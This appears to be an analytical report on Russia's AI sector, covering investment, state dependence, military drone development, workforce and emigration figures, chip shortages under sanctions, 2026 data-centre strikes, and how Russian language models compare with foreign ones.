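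Private investment in AI was small. Russian companies invested $172.5 million in AI in 2019, most of it in servers, IT services and applications. Much of this was therefore spending by firms that wanted to use AI, not capital for start-ups. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology estimated that Russia had about 2 percent of the world's AI start-ups but attracted only 0.3 percent of the investment. By those estimates, the average Russian start-up received about a seventh as much as start-ups elsewhere.

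Petrella and colleagues counted 193 AI start-ups in Russia, 1,226 in China and 8,161 in the United States. Russia has 2 percent of that total, which probably overstates its share worldwide because the total excludes other countries.

CNA nevertheless calls the private AI sector "surprisingly vigorous" for a country with Russia's economic problems. A map by the same Moscow institute showed 420 AI companies in February 2021, with computer vision and business analytics as the largest groups. CNA accepts that state money was needed for basic infrastructure. Much of that money went through Skolkovo, the technology park outside Moscow that the government launched in 2010 as an answer to Silicon Valley. Skolkovo gives grants to start-ups, hosts research centres, rents out computing power and introduces firms to investors. Under the Digital Economy programme, start-ups could receive up to 20 million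 rubles and large projects up to 300 million.

The disagreement is over whether subsidies and state companies were crowding out private investors, in which case a smaller state role would help. The state's role looks more like a response to the shortage of capital than its original cause, because foreign venture investment was already falling and public money was replacing it. A start-up that lost its Skolkovo grant in 2020 would probably not have found a private investor to take over. However, a system that rewards good connections gives private investors little reason to come back.

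### Dependence on the state since 2022

In September 2022, with sanctions in force and skilled workers leaving, CNA forecast that Russian AI companies would rely increasingly on the government and large corporations. It expected start-ups to need grants or partnerships with bigger companies to survive, though it thought some might find partners in China.

Yandex has moved in the direction CNA predicted. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors, ending the foreign ownership that had worried the Kremlin. The government kept Yandex at a distance in 2019, but Bondar notes that the company is now represented on the presidential AI commission, which oversees AI policy. The commission was created in February 2026 and includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. Yandex's place on it is evidence of political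 more than financial dependence, since the company still has a large commercial business.

Language models may tie companies more closely to the state. In 2023, Sber launched GigaChat and Yandex launched YandexGPT. Bondar reports that in November 2025 Putin insisted that public administration, the security services and defence use only AI developed in Russia. Such a rule would reserve many valuable customers for the few Russian companies able to build large models. Those companies would then have strong reasons to please officials and less reason to match foreign competitors.

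The Defence Ministry also tried to centralise its AI work. It announced plans for an AI department in April 2021 and formally created it in August 2022, saying it needed to consolidate research scattered across its own departments, research institutes and defence companies. CNA's analysts expected existing military AI projects to report to the new department. This was the ministry's second attempt in a short time to bring the work together, as ERA had been its main AI centre for only three years. The Defense AI Observatory (DAIO) in Hamburg found that Russian leaders had also pressed for extensive civil-military cooperation, which CNA had found lacking in 2021.

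That cooperation has often started outside the ministry. Bondar traces the Molniya, a cheap drone, to engineers and volunteers who designed it in garages. After it proved useful at the front, the government paid to expand production and a company called Sudoplatov took charge of manufacturing. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov has said he is satisfied with this "garage-level" development. In CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, Bondar argues that military AI capabilities "cannot be built, can only be grown". The armed forces also seem less attached to grand designs than before. They no longer give priority to building a single, comprehensive automated command system, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*.

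CNA's forecast fits only part of this. Volunteers can invent something without the state, but they need state money to produce it in large numbers. The Molniya is also an unusual success. Hundreds of similar garage projects did not get the same support, and the system may have wasted a great deal of effort on them, even though it looks efficient when judged by its successes.

Bondar's comparison of two drone makers suggests that ownership matters less than CNA or Petrella and colleagues assumed. Kronshtadt is privately held but depended almost entirely on government contracts. It advertised ambitious AI plans but delivered little. By August 2025 it had lost a strategic investor, subcontractors were suing it, and industry observers expected it to go bankrupt. ZALA Aero has ties to Kalashnikov, which CNA lists among Rostec's subsidiaries, but it also sells to civilian customers. Its software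 finds faults in energy infrastructure and hotspots in wildfires, which gives it data and regular practice that a purely military supplier lacks.

Bondar believes that ZALA's military drones use the same software as its civilian system, IRRA. Her evidence is thin, mainly an interview in which a drone operator called an AI feature "Ira". Having more than one kind of customer is a commercial advantage whether or not the military drones use that software.

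## Shortages of skilled people and computing hardware

Sber, Yandex and the Defence Ministry all need processors and people who can build AI systems. Russia was short of both even before it invaded Ukraine. Edmonds and colleagues gave a chapter of their report to education and the workforce but only about a page to hardware, though the hardware shortage has since become at least as serious as the shortage of skilled people.

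### How many AI specialists Russia had

CNA's chapter gives several workforce figures, which are easy to confuse because they count different people. In the table, MIPT stands for the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology.

| Figure | Whom it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 to 1 million | IT workers of all kinds that Russia lacked | A senior digital ministry official, 2021 |
| 6,000 to 6,500 | People working as AI developers | German Gref, head of Sber, May 2019 |
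| 16,000 | Active AI researchers, probably including neighbouring fields | MIPT, for 2019 |
| About 18,300 | Graduates in subjects relevant to AI, such as applied mathematics | MIPT, for 2019 |
| About 2,000 | Those of the 18,300 who studied at six leading AI universities | MIPT, for 2019 |
| 650 | AI specialists completing higher education each year | AI federal project, for 2019 |

Only the first figure measures a shortage, and most of the missing workers were not AI specialists. Gref complained that a single Microsoft laboratory employed more people than there were AI developers in all of Russia. CNA presents his estimate as current in 2021, but he had made it two years earlier. The 16,000 researchers are a much more loosely defined group. Russia published 4,340 AI papers in peer-reviewed journals in 2019 but only 16 at AI conferences, where much of the field's best work appears.

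Forecasts of demand vary even more. The director of the government's project on staff for the digital economy expected AI to require another 95,000 people a year, and the education ministry predicted a shortage of 2 million experts by 2025. Yet in 2023 the science ministry and the AI Alliance put demand at only 70,000 graduates by 2030, according to Interfax's *Russia would need 70,000 IT graduates by 2030* (2023). Interfax calls them IT graduates, but the Higher School of Economics calls them AI specialists. The larger forecasts probably include people who would use AI at work without building it. The education ministry expected one in five employees with non-routine tasks to be using AI at work by 2022.

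### Why people left and what the state tried

Pay was probably the main reason skilled workers left Russia. Edmonds and colleagues cite an estimate by Petrella and colleagues that Russian IT developers earned about 25 percent as much as Americans in the same jobs. CNA does not say whether the estimate adjusts for lower prices in Russia, which would narrow the gap in living standards. CNA also lists poor opportunities and political repression as reasons for leaving. Foreign employers were keen to hire, and 46 percent of the leading researchers who published on AI in 2019 worked for American employers.

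Defence companies had particular trouble. In 2016 half were short of staff, and only 4 percent of their specialists were under 30. Petrella and colleagues blamed this mainly on low state investment in technology. Russian firms tried longer contracts, higher salaries and foreign recruits, but too many people still left. In 2020 business representatives warned the prime minister that the pandemic could drive 10,000 to 15,000 IT specialists abroad by the end of 2021. That estimate may be too high, because such warnings are also requests for help.

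The state responded mainly by training more people. In December 2020 Innopolis University in Tatarstan opened what CNA calls Russia's first AI institute, and other universities added degrees in data science, robotics and neural networks. Schools in all 85 regions used online games called "Digit Lesson" to teach children about machine learning, and the education ministry planned to try out AI lessons in computer science classes from September 2021. Adults in 48 regions could take up to 72 hours of free online courses. A programming contest called Digital Breakthrough, with job offers and contracts as prizes, drew 94,333 registrations in 2020.

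These numbers measure interest more than skill. Many people who register for a contest never finish it, and a child who played a game about neural networks in 2020 may not look for a job until the 2030s. Distance was another obstacle, as the average resident of the Moscow region lived 8 kilometres from a university, compared with 474 kilometres in Khabarovsk Territory in the Far East. The government had also missed its 2012 target of having five universities in the world's top 100 by 2020. By February 2021 only Moscow State University had made it, and only in two of the three main rankings.

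The AI federal project had the more useful target of raising the number of AI specialists completing higher education from 650 a year to 4,241 by 2024. CNA took these figures from a December 2019 version. The project's official passport followed eight months later and may have changed them.

Russia may well have met the target, but no official count for 2024 seems to be public. Growing from 650 graduates to 4,241 in five years requires an increase of about 45 percent a year, which would have meant roughly 2,000 graduates in 2022. The revised strategy gives about 3,000 for that year, so Russia was ahead of schedule if both documents count the same degrees. But the six leading AI universities alone already had three times as many graduates in relevant subjects as the official 650, so officials could have raised the figure a good deal by reclassifying existing courses.

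The next target, 15,500 graduates a year by 2030, leaves a smaller margin for losses. A steady rise from the 2022 level would produce about 80,000 graduates between 2023 and 2030, about 10,000 more than the government expects the economy to need. If more than about one in eight emigrated or took other work, too few would remain to meet that need.

### Emigration and lost partners

Emigration grew sharply after the invasion. CNA's 2022 follow-up paper describes the brain drain as "exponentially" worse but gives no number. The government had offered IT workers tax exemptions and cheap mortgages, without results, and had put another 1 billion rubles ($16.5 million) into AI training. Officials and companies considered bringing back a Soviet rule that would make graduates with state-funded places work for three years at specified technology organisations. This might keep new graduates for a while,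 but it would not help retain experienced engineers.

Reliable counts of the AI specialists who have left or returned since then are hard to find. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) still lists the exodus of skilled workers among the causes of Russia's labour shortage. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, writes of "huge numbers" of emigrants, and his best evidence is the companies they have built. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up Nebius in the Netherlands, and in 2025 the company signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Former employees of the Russian bank Tinkoff founded Plata, a fast-growing digital bank in Latin America.

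Founders like these could work almost anywhere, so their choices are weak evidence of what the average programmer did. Kiselev's explanation applies more widely. He blames weak property rights and courts, and argues that no global company would let Russian state agencies see its clients' data. If he is right, higher pay or an end to sanctions would not be enough to bring such businesses back.

Russia also lost partnerships with foreign institutions. A partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had helped establish the Skolkovo technology park. Samsung's IT Academy had taught AI and other subjects to more than 1,000 students a year at 34 Russian universities. By September 2022, MIT and Samsung had withdrawn from Russia, and American, European and South Korean sanctions had made cooperation on AI largely impossible. China did not join the sanctions, but Huawei left part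 of the Russian market and sharply reduced its joint research. The company feared secondary sanctions, which the United States can impose on foreign companies that deal with sanctioned ones.

The United Arab Emirates also did not join the sanctions. Before the war, the Russian university Skoltech had been planning an AI laboratory with the University of Sharjah, and the facial recognition company VisionLabs had opened an office in Dubai, where the police used its software. Ties like these could bring Russian firms customers and some money, but they replaced only a small part of what Russia had lost with MIT and Samsung.

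### Dependence on foreign chips

Training an AI model means doing enormous numbers of similar calculations at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this much faster than ordinary processors, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones.

Edmonds and colleagues found that Russia ranked low in supercomputing and that its scientists were pressing for a national plan. Skoltech had a supercomputer called Zhores, and Sber had one called Christofari. Sber opened Christofari to outside developers through its cloud service in December 2020, so Russian start-ups could rent serious computing power at home. Sber, a rich state bank, could buy advanced hardware, but it had developed Christofari with Nvidia, so the machine was not evidence that Russia could make such hardware itself. The country's electronics industry was small and worked mostly for the military, so AI developers relied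 on chip technology from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.

Even processors designed in Russia were made abroad. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* explains that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced chips for two Russian designers, MCST and Baikal Electronics. TSMC stopped deliveries after the invasion, leaving more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors in Taiwan. Moving to another factory would have required an almost complete redesign, and Chinese manufacturers refused the work for fear of secondary sanctions. The Russian chips were general-purpose processors for servers and personal computers, so they would not have replaced Nvidia's GPUs anyway.

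### Chips and computing power in 2026

Accounts differ on how many advanced chips still reach Russia. A Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), states that sanctions have halted imports of the American chips needed to train AI models. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites an estimate by the Russian company Kodik that parallel imports of GPU servers, which are made without the manufacturer's permission, fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, while delivery times rose from two months to six. This is one company's estimate for one route, and Russian businesses were looking for others, so the total may be higher.

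China has not solved Russia's shortage of computing hardware. Gref went there in May 2026 to discuss access to the country's most advanced chips, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

Kazakhstan may be more useful. Freedom Holding, a large financial company there, announced in October that it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest B300 chips, and in November President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan. A new Russian decree lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. However, Freedom's owner cut his business links with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and the Russian news site SecurityLab reported in November that US export controls now cover Russian customers who rent AI servers in other countries. A Russian company that rented Nvidia chips in Kazakhstan could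 therefore need permission from both the US government and the Russian security services.

CNews reported that in October 2026 a working group under a Russian government subcommittee proposed relaxing the government's rules on foreign technology to allow foreign GPUs in state systems and critical infrastructure, because Russia had none of its own. A year earlier Putin had insisted that the state use only AI developed in Russia, which is compatible with the proposal only if "Russian AI" means the software.

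The same month, Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Sber and Yandex that held about 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity. Most services were soon running again, though Yandex said it had permanently lost about 3 percent of the affected cloud customers' data. The newspaper *Kommersant* expected full repairs to take up to six months, The Moscow Times reports. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), an article from the science news site T-invariant, suggests that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

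Four computing specialists told T-invariant that a fire could ruin Yandex's servers without reaching them, because Yandex cools them with outside air. Smoke can carry soot through the filters and onto the circuit boards, where the carbon conducts electricity and causes short circuits. All three of Yandex's supercomputers were out of service, including Chervonenkis, the most powerful publicly disclosed machine in Russia. The specialists inferred the damage from the cooling system, so the real losses could be smaller.

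These losses make the revised strategy's target of one exaflop of computing capacity by 2030 harder to reach. It is difficult to say how much harder, because no current national total seems to be public. Data-centre capacity, which the Russia Program puts at about 2.6 gigawatts in April 2024, is a poor substitute because it measures electrical power, and most of those servers may be running websites and banking systems. The difficulty also depends on the numerical precision at which the exaflop is measured, since a chip can do far more calculations a second at the low precision that suits AI than at the high precision used to rank supercomputers.

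Even before the strikes, some leading figures in Russian AI had modest ambitions for supercomputing. T-invariant's *Sunny peak of Sparrow Hills* (2024) quotes Katerina Tikhonova, head of Moscow State University's AI institute, as saying that Russia was "following trends rather than creating them". She described the country's approach as more pragmatic, with a focus on drones and the oil and gas industry.

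### How Russian models compare

According to Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race*, Russian companies began to take language models seriously only after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. He found that none of their models could compete with the latest versions of ChatGPT or cause the kind of surprise that China's DeepSeek had. CSET's *While the US and China compete for AI dominance* (2025) highlights a *Business Insider* article that reached a similar conclusion about GigaChat MAX, Sber's leading model at the time. The experts cited in the article blamed a lack of innovation, a weak private sector and the war.

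Industry leaders were more optimistic. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) reports that in September 2025 they put Russia about six months behind its global competitors, though they had an obvious interest in a low figure. In July 2026, Kiselev called products like GigaChat niche ones, made for the domestic market and especially the state. He is judging commercial importance rather than technical quality, so both views could be right. A model only six months behind may still find few customers abroad if better ones are already on sale there.

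Russian developers can also catch up by starting from somebody else's model. Several Chinese companies publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. T-Bank (formerly Tinkoff) further trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family on Russian text and code, which it estimates saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training from scratch. The Russia Program says that models from Yandex and Sber are "reportedly" based on Chinese ones too. It concludes that Russian companies can adapt models but not train them from scratch. That may be too sweeping, since Yandex had three working supercomputers until October 2026.

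If most Russian models are built on Chinese ones, their lag is a poor measure of Russian ability. T-Bank has to wait for Alibaba to publish a new Qwen model before adapting it, but can then achieve in a few months what would have taken far more time and hardware to develop alone. This dependence is less dangerous than relying on a Taiwanese factory, because nobody can take back a model once a company has downloaded it. However, Alibaba could stop publishing new models, and Russian companies would still need imported processors to run the ones they already have.
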